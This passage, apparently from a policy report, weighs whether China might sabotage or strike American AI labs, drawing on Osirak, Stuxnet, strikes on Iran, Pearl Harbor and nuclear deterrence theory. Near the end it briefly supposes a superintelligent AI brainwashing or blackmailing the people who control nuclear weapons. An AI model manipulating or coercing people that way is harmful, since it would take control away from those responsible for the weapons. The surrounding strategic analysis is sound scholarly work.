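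The raid seems to have made Saddam more determined to get the bomb. Before it, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan. Afterwards it secretly began enriching uranium at sites that Israel and the United States mostly did not know about. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, although former colleagues have disputed other parts of his story. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war and years of intrusive inspections.

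Israel moved from sabotage to an open strike, the order Delaney expects China to follow. It struck openly when sabotage had failed and it had little time left to act. However, the strike carried little risk for Israel because Iraq could not retaliate strongly.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to 2026

The campaign against Iran has lasted much longer. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* traces Israel's alleged cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations back to 2007. Georgia Tech counts ten nuclear scientists killed between 2007 and the open attack of 2025.

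The best-known operation is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built. It changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines in 2009 and 2010. The worm then spread to computers outside Iran by accident, and security researchers found it. Iran did not go to war over the attack. It replaced the machines quickly and its output of enriched uranium kept rising, so many outside analysts put the delay to its programme at a few months at most. American officials thought the delay was up to two years.

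In *Our Own Worst Enemy* (2012), Disney argued that sabotage and other Western pressure were encouraging Iran to seek a bomb. Some later events fit his argument. After Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist was assassinated in November 2020, the Iranian parliament ordered more enrichment and fewer inspections. Days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. But Iran had been expanding its programme since 2018, when the United States left the agreement that limited it, so sabotage can't be the only cause.

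Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an open attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, some of them perhaps still secret. The two countries first fired missiles directly at each other in 2024. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined in with its heaviest conventional bombs, although Iran's facilities were still spread out and some were perhaps still secret.

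Estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme again differed. An early American intelligence assessment suggested a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, while the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency's inspectors, who could no longer confirm the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

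*Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, published in November 2025 by the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, said the attacks had incapacitated all three countries' programmes. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their aims this time went well beyond its nuclear sites, but the second war makes it hard to believe that either government thought the first had solved the problem. Iran's retaliation reached several neighbouring countries and hit data centres in the Gulf.

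### How far the record applies

In nearly all of these cases the stronger state attacked or thought about attacking the weaker one. In a Chinese attack on American AI, the attacker would be the weaker state, since the United States has a larger nuclear arsenal and leads in AI. The only comparable attack on record was in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, the site of Israel's main nuclear facility, although Israel already had nuclear weapons. The missiles landed far from their target, and Iraq was already losing a war against an American-led coalition. No state has openly attacked the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime.

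That is some reason to think an open Chinese strike is unlikely. Secret sabotage is different, because the Iranian case shows that it can go on for years without starting a general war. But Iran was weak and had good reason to limit its response. The United States would be under less pressure to limit its own.

China might also gain more from a delay. Of the attacks up to 2007, the two in peacetime caused only modest delays, and many of the wartime raids missed their targets. A one-year delay matters little to a country that needs ten years to build a bomb. But Chinese models are only six or seven months behind American ones, so a delay as long as the one the Pentagon claimed in Iran would give China more than enough time to catch up. Delaying the United States would be much harder, though. Israel could set Iraq and Syria back by destroying one building in each country, whereas the United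 States has several large AI campuses, the money to replace what it loses, and models that it can copy to other sites.

The attacks that caused the most delay came long before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker had the weakest justification. If AI follows the same pattern, China would do the most damage by attacking before its leaders could be confident that superintelligence was coming or that the United States would get there first. By the time they were sure, an attack might achieve little.

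### Japan in 1941

Japan did attack the much stronger United States in 1941 because it expected its own position to get worse. It was fighting in China and imported about 80% of its oil from the United States. When Japan occupied southern Indochina in July, the United States froze its assets and cut off the oil. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less in a major war.

The United States had also begun a huge naval building programme the year before. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to 30% by 1944. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to withdraw from China, which the army would not accept. In November Prime Minister Tojo Hideki told a conference of leaders that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing.

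Japan's leaders knew they could not conquer the United States, and several doubted that Japan could win a long war. They planned to cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and hold a defensive line until the American government tired of fighting and agreed to a settlement. The plan failed, and the attack united the American public behind the war.

China's situation is similar in some ways. The United States is again restricting a rival's access to something it needs, this time advanced chips, and a Chinese leader who expected superintelligence could also believe that the chance to act would soon be gone. But Japan was about to run out of oil, whereas China makes chips of its own, and its industry and armed forces are still growing. Nuclear weapons would also make it harder for Beijing to count on a limited war, as Tokyo did.

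Japan attacked the American ships that could interfere while it took the resources it needed. It did not attack the shipyards to stop the new American fleet from being built, because they were out of reach. The closest modern equivalent would be a war for Taiwan and its chip factories, with an attack on the American forces that might defend the island.

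## What Beijing believes about the race and what it can see

Japanese planners in 1941 could estimate how many warships the United States was building and when they would be ready. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American AI would have no comparable figures. Before attacking, they would have to conclude, from evidence that experts interpret differently, that superintelligence was near and that they could not accept an American one.

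### What Chinese leaders seem to want

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how AGI could change the rivalry between the United States and China. Stokes, a former White House official, considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and thinks the best description is a messy mix of all four. AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it may never do so.

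Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI at all (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). American Affairs, a policy journal, describes this as perhaps the most influential view in China and likens it to treating AI as a kind of electricity. On that view, the country that uses AI most widely gains the most, and a rival's breakthrough does not end the contest.

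Official documents mostly fit this description. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China had to face up to its weaknesses in AI, build its own chips and basic software, and concentrate on applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, whose main targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that was secretly racing for superintelligence might publish the same things. But officials across China use the plan to decide what to work on, so a plan written to mislead foreigners would misdirect them too.

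Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long said that his goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and was only a step towards superintelligence. These ideas are therefore familiar in China, and the country's leaders could adopt them quickly if they began to believe these executives.

Many Chinese experts doubt that the American method will work. American Affairs describes a school that favours "embodied AI", which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. Its supporters tend to think that making language models larger will not lead to AGI. Embodied AI appears in China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, and it suits a country with a strong robotics industry. Leaders who accept this school's view have little reason to fear an American lead in language models.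 However, if they were wrong, they might not find out until the United States was far ahead, and they would then have to decide quickly how to respond.

Chinese leaders might also believe that AGI was coming without expecting it to be decisive. Stokes argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and that doing so would sometimes be too expensive or fail. In Powell's model, a Chinese leader who agreed would expect a smaller and slower shift in power.

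Hendrycks, the lead author of the MAIM proposal, and his colleague Adam Khoja think Beijing sees the danger more clearly than this. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that many American security analysts understand what superintelligence could do and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too. It offers no Chinese evidence for that assumption. Even if the assumption is right, Xi and the few people around him, rather than the analysts, would make the decision.

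Exercises give some idea of what might happen if leaders held such beliefs. In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI, teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. But the game's developers found that several teams often reach such AI at about the same time, so the fear of a single winner can be mistaken. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated national security adviser during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants who believed that the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses.

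Both results agree with Burdette and Demelash's finding about beliefs. But the RAND participants were advising an American government, and players in any game can start a war without living through it. The exercises are better evidence about which beliefs lead people to choose force than about how often real leaders would use it.

### Letting the Americans go first

Instead of racing or attacking, China could let American companies pay for the discoveries, then copy or steal them and try to put them to better use. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes China as an "aggressive fast follower" whose laboratories trail American ones by months and spend a fraction as much.

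A follower can learn from published research, hire people who know how a model works, or use distillation. It can also steal the trained model, which is a file of numbers, and avoid repeating the training. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks American companies are far from able to keep sophisticated state hackers out, and for this reason he expects other countries to stay close behind the United States (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

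This strategy removes most of the motive to strike if China can catch up before the United States has turned its lead into overwhelming power. Suppose Americans would need two years to build new weapons and factories with superintelligence, and China could copy the system within six months. China would be weaker for a while, but probably not helpless. It would also have a reason to leave American laboratories alone, because an attack that stopped their work would leave China with nothing new to copy. Poor security at American companies may therefore make an attack less likely, though it would also give China some of the benefits of their research.

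The strategy is much less useful if the lead becomes decisive within weeks. It also depends on access to the best models, which companies might keep to themselves during an intelligence explosion, as Alexander expects. That would rule out distillation, and China would then depend on theft just when American security was likely to be tightest.

Compute is the other obstacle. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that models are easy to copy but hardware is not. If China stole the best American model on the day it was finished, but the United States had seven times as much compute, the ratio that *AI 2027* assumes for August 2027, the United States could run seven times as many copies. If the copies did AI research and progress rose in proportion to their number, American research would go seven times as fast as China's. If progress rose only with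 the square root of their number, because many copies would duplicate each other's work, it would still go about 2.6 times as fast. China would fall behind again and have to steal the next model too.

Chinese laboratories have become good at working with fewer chips. In his written testimony, Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters, the numbers set in training, for each piece of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have also changed how their models handle long texts, which saves memory and computing. These methods make a chip shortage less harmful, but Chinese companies publish many of them, so American companies can use them too. American companies also spend far more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion.

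Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives such advantages less weight, arguing that the lead on benchmarks changes hands every month and brings no lasting benefit. That fairly describes the contest between companies but is less true of the one between countries, because American models have kept their lead. But China has stayed close behind, so following has worked well enough until now. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to consider an attack only if they expected following to stop working.

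### What can be seen from outside

Some signs of AI progress are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and its electricity supply gives a rough limit on how many chips it can run. American companies also publish test results and tell investors what they plan to build. But Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, points out in her chapter of a joint publication with colleagues that there is no measure of AI progress comparable to counting missiles. Much of the progress is in data, private code and closed computer clusters.

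In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, also a political scientist, describes four problems this poses for a government that has to decide when to sabotage a rival.

Chips, compute and data centres are easy to watch, but they may not show how close a rival is to superintelligence. A better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data could matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials and AI developers in January 2025 because it needed much less money and equipment than they expected. Beijing could miss a similar advance inside an American company.

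A laboratory could also make a breakthrough and use it before foreign spies notice it, understand it and persuade their leaders that it is real.

The work is also spread over many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some at several sites. He still thinks China can monitor American work more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese work, because American companies are poorly protected, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own people closely. But many leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models, which makes part of their work easy to follow.

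Spying can also make things worse. An American company that finds a Chinese agent on its staff can't tell whether he was sent to measure its progress or to steal its model. Each government also has a reason to spread false information that makes its own programme look less advanced, to avoid being attacked by the other.

These problems can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a false negative, China misses a real American breakthrough. In a false positive, it sees one that isn't there, perhaps because an American company has bought a huge number of chips only to serve its customers. False positives could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the United States is within a year of superintelligence. Chinese intelligence has a warning sign that appears 90% of the time when this is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If the sign appears, the chance that the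 danger is real rises only to about 32%:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two in three such alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they reply that critics such as Arnold are describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopt the MAIM proposal. That may be a good defence of the proposal, but it does not make China's decision easier.

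Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They add that the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Later, checks on chip locations and inspections of data centres could make the line clearer.

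Automated research is a better warning sign than a high benchmark score, because it could drive an intelligence explosion. Experts in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) also recommended watching for automated research and thought benchmarks were a poor measure of strategic risk.

American companies now publish figures on how far they have automated AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March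 2028.

A Chinese analyst could take that date as a deadline, or dismiss it as advertising because both companies need investors. The share of automated research can rise from 26% to 50% to 90% without any one dramatic event, so it may never be obvious that the threshold has been reached. Stokes raises the same difficulty about AGI, whose arrival may be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders.

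### Too early or too late

An attack would probably do the most damage when the evidence to justify it was weakest, as with nuclear programmes. By the time the evidence was strong, the Americans might have had time to protect their work.

The test from earlier in this report, (q₀ − q₁) × L > C, shows the effect. In the table below, the gain from attacking is the chance of an intolerable defeat, times the share of that chance an attack would remove, times the harm of such a defeat, which is set at 100. The expected harm to China from attacking is set at 10. All the numbers are invented.

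| When China attacks | Chance of defeat without an attack | Share of the danger removed | Gain | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 60% | 3 | No |
| In between | 40% | 50% | 20 | Yes |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9 | No |

An attack makes sense only in the middle period. It would never be worthwhile if the attacker's losses were 25, as they might easily be after an open strike, but would be worthwhile from the start if they were only 2.

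Chinese leaders would also have to recognise the middle period, when the evidence was no longer weak but their position was not yet hopeless, while they were in it. The CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb despite years of watching. Beijing might do better if AI improved steadily over several years. If research suddenly accelerated, China could go from having weak evidence to being in a hopeless position in a few months, with almost no middle period.

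Arnold thinks a frightened government might attack in such a situation without waiting for proof, because it would fear a rival's permanent dominance more than retaliation. He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The Americans might expect China to attack if it thinks they are close to superintelligence, and so attack first. China would know this and have a reason to attack even earlier.

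But the same uncertainty can lead to inaction. A Chinese official who recommends an attack has to explain why this warning is different from earlier ones that came to nothing, while an official who recommends more spying risks much less in the short term. Leaders who think they can still catch up will probably prefer to wait, and may keep waiting until an attack would no longer work.

### Whether ambiguity or speed is the greater danger

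Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Moving through this period quickly could therefore be safer. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid wars that neither side wanted.

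Her argument depends on each government being able to follow the other's progress through test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, even if companies keep the details secret. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years.

Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He thinks speed is the danger, because companies afraid of losing will cut corners on safety and security, and governments will have too little time to deal with the crises that follow. He points out that leading companies, which sometimes used to hold new models back for months, now spend only days or weeks on outside testing. A state that thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might also feel it had to strike first.

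The two agree more than this suggests, since Kreps wants a race that is both fast and open, and Brundage doubts that a fast race would be open. Their disagreement matches Fearon's two explanations for war. If China wrongly believes that the United States is about to build superintelligence, better information could prevent an attack. If China is right, better information would only confirm the coming shift in power, and the commitment problem would remain.

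If the United States really is about to win, Brundage's worry seems more serious. A fast race would leave little time for a deal and make it harder for China to catch up by copying. It might also leave China too little time to organise an attack, but leaders who expected this could decide to act sooner. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter, adds that a government might attack because it feared an AI-assisted first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

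### How talk of strikes sounds in Beijing

Chinese leaders also have to judge what the United States might do to China. Stokes recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI if a surprise breakthrough meant China was about to get there first. At an online event on 3 September 2026, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) carried the story across Asia.

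His options include diplomacy, spying, sabotage and bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. He also wants the United States to prepare to copy or steal Chinese AGI, so he favours the fast-follower strategy when he imagines his own country behind.

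Global Times, a nationalist newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, led with the bombing. It said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism, and stressed that people move between CNAS and senior government jobs, so an extreme idea could later become policy. It presented the study as a sign that American efforts to contain Chinese technology were turning into "fantasies of force". But it also called for open international cooperation on AI and did not threaten American data centres.

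Another Chinese-language commentary, from 华侨网, was more careful about what the study meant. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres") accepted that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but argued that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that bombing Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers.

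Neither article shows what Xi or his generals think, but they do show how differently the two sides can understand the same proposal. Stokes sees studying the options as a precaution against a Chinese breakthrough that may never happen. A Chinese planner could reasonably take it as evidence that the United States would use force to keep its lead, which would make a conflict seem harder to avoid. If he came to expect an imminent American attack, he could recommend striking first even if he didn't believe superintelligence was near.

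## What China's nuclear weapons can protect and what they can threaten

China has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities, a protection that Iraq and Iran lacked. If those weapons would still deter the United States after it built superintelligence, China could lose the race and survive, and its leaders would have much less reason to attack. Before the race was over, they might also threaten nuclear war unless the United States stopped trying to build superintelligence.

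### The arsenal in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, some 20 more than a year before. The United States has around 3,700, according to *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026), Schneider says he thinks the Pentagon's estimates tend to be too low, and quotes an American commander who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

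The number of warheads that would survive an attack matters more than the total. Kristensen and Korda think China stores the vast majority of its warheads separately from its missiles and had at most about 34 deployed in January. China has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and one may now be at sea with warheads on board nearly all the time. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* says the Pentagon believes the newest of these missiles can hit the continental United States from the submarines' patrol areas. China also appears to have put missiles into more than 100 new silos, though there is no public evidence that these missiles carry nuclear warheads.

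China is working on an early-warning system that would let it launch these missiles before an attack destroyed them. The Pentagon says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so leaders would have perhaps 20 minutes to decide whether to launch their own. They would have much less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

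### Why the deterrent might survive

In a chapter on nuclear weapons in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, will not undo nuclear deterrence.

Fearon starts from a point made by the economist Thomas Schelling. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy those cities even while it is losing on the battlefield, so even a much stronger enemy can't safely invade it. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at around 60 warheads. Yet the United States has been unable to disarm North Korea, let alone overthrow its government. The American economy is already vastly larger than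 North Korea's, so Fearon doubts that further growth from AI would make much difference.

To escape this situation with China, the United States would have to disable or destroy China's nuclear weapons before launch, or intercept them in flight.

Fearon expects hacking to fail against a careful enemy. Governments already air-gap much of their nuclear command systems, keeping the computers physically disconnected from outside networks, and China could do this more thoroughly. Some orders still have to travel by radio, but strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect them. Air gaps can be breached, as the Stuxnet worm showed when it got into Iran's air-gapped plant at Natanz, probably on a memory stick. But a successful hack would probably disable China's weapons only temporarily, so the United States would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before Chinese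 engineers repaired the damage.

A physical attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real Chinese forces. AI could run better simulations, but these would rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

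Suppose China had 200 warheads ready to fire at the United States, and an American attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two warheads would survive. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13% (0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times). An American president would also have to trust the 99% figure. If a flaw that affected the whole attack made that figure too high, dozens of warheads might survive.

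Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder. China could overwhelm it with more missiles and cheap decoys, or use missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also bypass the defences with underwater drones, or by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the United States in advance. Russia has similarly developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-armed torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences, and it claims to have tested one in October 2025. Smuggling bombs might itself start a war if the Americans found one hidden in one of their cities.

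### What more computing power can't fix

Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist about whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Geist thinks it could not, because of the difficulty of sensor fusion, which is combining reports from satellites, radars and underwater microphones into one picture of where the targets are. To do this, an attacker has to work out which reports refer to the same object. According to Fearon, Geist concludes that this may be too hard for any computer, even a quantum one, and that the defender can make it harder still by adding decoys.

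For example, if three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their reports. Shortcuts can find the best match quickly for two sensors, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more.

Greater intelligence also cannot make up for missing information. Fearon imagines a general who privately tosses a coin to choose his line of attack. No computer could know the result before he gave the order. Chinese missile crews could likewise choose their hiding places at random.

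These arguments make a stronger case that an attacker couldn't be certain of success than that it couldn't have good odds. Computers often find useful approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly, and a crew that picks its hiding place at random still has to drive there, perhaps in view of a satellite. But an answer that is usually right isn't enough for an attacker that needs to destroy every warhead.

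### The case for a decisive advantage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that superintelligence might bring a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. They suggest that AI might reveal submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate every mobile launcher, or produce a missile defence that works. They also stress that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so it could produce weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

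Their case is strongest if several of these advances happen together. In the example above, two of the 200 Chinese warheads would survive on average. If American defences then stopped nine in ten of those, the chance that none would land rises from 13% to 82%. An 18% chance of losing at least one city is still terrible, but a president might accept it in a crisis if the alternative seemed worse.

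How quickly each side can prepare could matter as much as the weapons. Fearon claims only that a well-prepared arsenal would survive, and China's is not yet very well prepared, with most of its warheads in storage and only six missile submarines. He expects China to adapt as the threat grows. It could move warheads onto missiles and disperse its launchers within days or weeks, but new submarines take years. But the United States would also need time to turn an AI's designs into working weapons and to train people to use them. China's deterrent is most at risk if superintelligence greatly shortens that process without China noticing.

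Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he thinks this fanciful. He objects that if people can assume AI has any power physics allows, no policy could protect against it. His objection is fair as a point about planning, but it doesn't show that such powers are impossible.

The other advantage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe is "subnuclear dominance". A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, or a new generation of drones, might let the United States subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons. Fearon replies that China could answer any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. But a threat to do so would be much less convincing when China's vital interests were not at stake. Fearon expects AI to help states seize or hold marginal territory, sometimes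 even against a nuclear power.

Subnuclear dominance seems much more likely than a strategic monopoly, at least in the first years after a breakthrough. It would probably leave the Communist Party in power, but China might lose its markets, its influence over its neighbours and its hope of gaining Taiwan. North Korea shows how much a small arsenal can protect, but it is poor and isolated, and Chinese leaders would hardly regard a similar outcome as a success. That outcome would also count as disempowerment by Delaney's definition. His main reason why Beijing might not expect to be disempowered is that nuclear deterrence is hard to defeat, and his estimate of 70% already allows for this.

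### Fear of losing the deterrent

Even if Fearon is right that China's nuclear deterrent would hold, Chinese leaders might attack because they believed it was about to fail. Mueller and Brundage both warn of this danger. Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, whereas AI could transform the military situation in weeks or months.

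But if China feared for its nuclear weapons, it could protect them instead of attacking data centres, for example by sending more submarines to sea or keeping more warheads on missiles. This would be much less likely to start a war than an attack on the United States, and it would help against many different American weapons. Fearon expects states to respond this way, and doubts that many leaders would plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime just because AI had made one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

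Some of these precautions would make such a crisis more dangerous. If China planned to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think AI could generate elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy. A Chinese commander who knew this might not trust either a warning or an all-clear.

### Whether a nuclear threat could stop the Americans

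A Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons unless the United States stopped work on superintelligence would be hard to believe. Carrying it out would invite retaliation from an arsenal six times the size of China's, so Chinese leaders would be choosing near-certain destruction now to avoid a defeat that might never come. Washington might still hesitate, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening.

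Schelling's solution to this problem was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes steps that make nuclear war more likely to start by accident or through loss of control, rather than threatening to start one deliberately. China might put its forces on alert or send its submarines to sea, and refuse to stand them down until the American project stopped. Its leaders would have to be willing to run some risk of nuclear war, but not to start one. The United States would then have to decide whether to run the same risk.

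Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. How much a side cares about the dispute may therefore matter as much as its strength. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less.

Suppose a nuclear war would do each country 1,000 units of harm, and stopping the American project is worth 30 units to China. China would then accept up to a 3% risk of war to stop it (30 ÷ 1,000). Finishing the project is worth 20 units to the United States, which would accept up to 2%. If China could raise the risk above 2%, the Americans should give way. But the belief that makes China desperate to stop the project, that superintelligence would decide the future of the world, would also make the United States more determined to finish it. Finishing it might then be worth 50 units to the Americans, who would accept up to a 5% risk, and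 China would have to back down first.

Neither side knows the other's limit. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might mistakenly think China was bluffing. China could show that it was serious by starting with smaller actions and escalating.

A Chinese demand that the United States stop its research would also be hard to enforce. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, and American aircraft could photograph them leaving. China can't fully see American research. The Americans could promise to stop and continue in secret, or expand their work a little at a time so that no single step seemed worth a nuclear crisis.

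A nuclear threat would also contradict China's policy. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) reports that the government repeated this pledge in a white paper in November 2025. According to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026), the government also promised in the white paper to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires, while American intelligence believed that China had filled about a third of its new missile silos.

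Outsiders can't verify China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a government that feared for its survival might break it. But the pledge makes a sudden nuclear threat over AI harder to believe, because China's public doctrine isn't built around using nuclear weapons early, and until recently its forces weren't either. Beijing could announce an exception, for example by saying it would treat a cyberattack on its nuclear command systems as a nuclear attack. That would be easier to believe than a threat over data centres, since it concerns the weapons themselves, but it would not stop the Americans from training a model.

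### A nuclear explosion high above the United States

The most serious action on Delaney's list is setting off nuclear warheads high above the United States. Radiation from each explosion would knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and the Earth's magnetic field would make them produce a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse lasts far less than a second and can damage electronics. A slower part can last for minutes and drives currents through long power lines. A single explosion at a height of 400 kilometres would have a direct line of sight to most of the continental United States.

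Delaney says a few such explosions are thought to be enough to damage electrical circuits very widely, including those in data centres, and to set AI development back by years. He doubts the United States could intercept every warhead if China launched several.

Others expect much less damage. In 1962 the United States exploded a large nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electricity stayed on. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, concluded in 2019 that one explosion might black out several states but would probably destroy few of the large transformers that take longest to replace. A commission created by Congress had warned that an attack could black out much of the country for a very long time, and its supporters thought the institute's conclusion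 too optimistic.

Nobody has tested such a pulse on a modern AI campus. Today's chips are more delicate than the electronics of 1962, but metal server racks and buildings partly shield them. The delay could be anything from weeks to years. A Chinese planner could not count on it lasting years, and the attack would start a nuclear war.

Washington would probably treat the explosion as a nuclear attack, though Beijing might hope otherwise because the blast would kill nobody on the ground. American officers would see nuclear missiles approaching and could not know that the warheads would explode at high altitude. A long blackout would also kill many people by cutting power to hospitals and water systems. The United States has built its nuclear forces to keep working after an electromagnetic pulse, so it could still retaliate.

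Delaney also lists small nuclear strikes on AI sites. China has a new bomber-launched missile that the Pentagon considers well suited to low-yield warheads but describes as a weapon for regional targets. To hit a data centre in Texas, China would probably need an intercontinental missile, and the Americans could not tell how large the warhead was until it landed.

### Early threats and late ones

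China can expect to survive losing the race as long as its nuclear deterrent works, so threats to start a nuclear war over American AI are hard to believe. If the deterrent were about to fail, Chinese leaders would have far more to lose and their threats would be more credible. But they might have only weeks to make those threats, and if the United States thought China was about to launch, it might be able to destroy China's nuclear weapons first.

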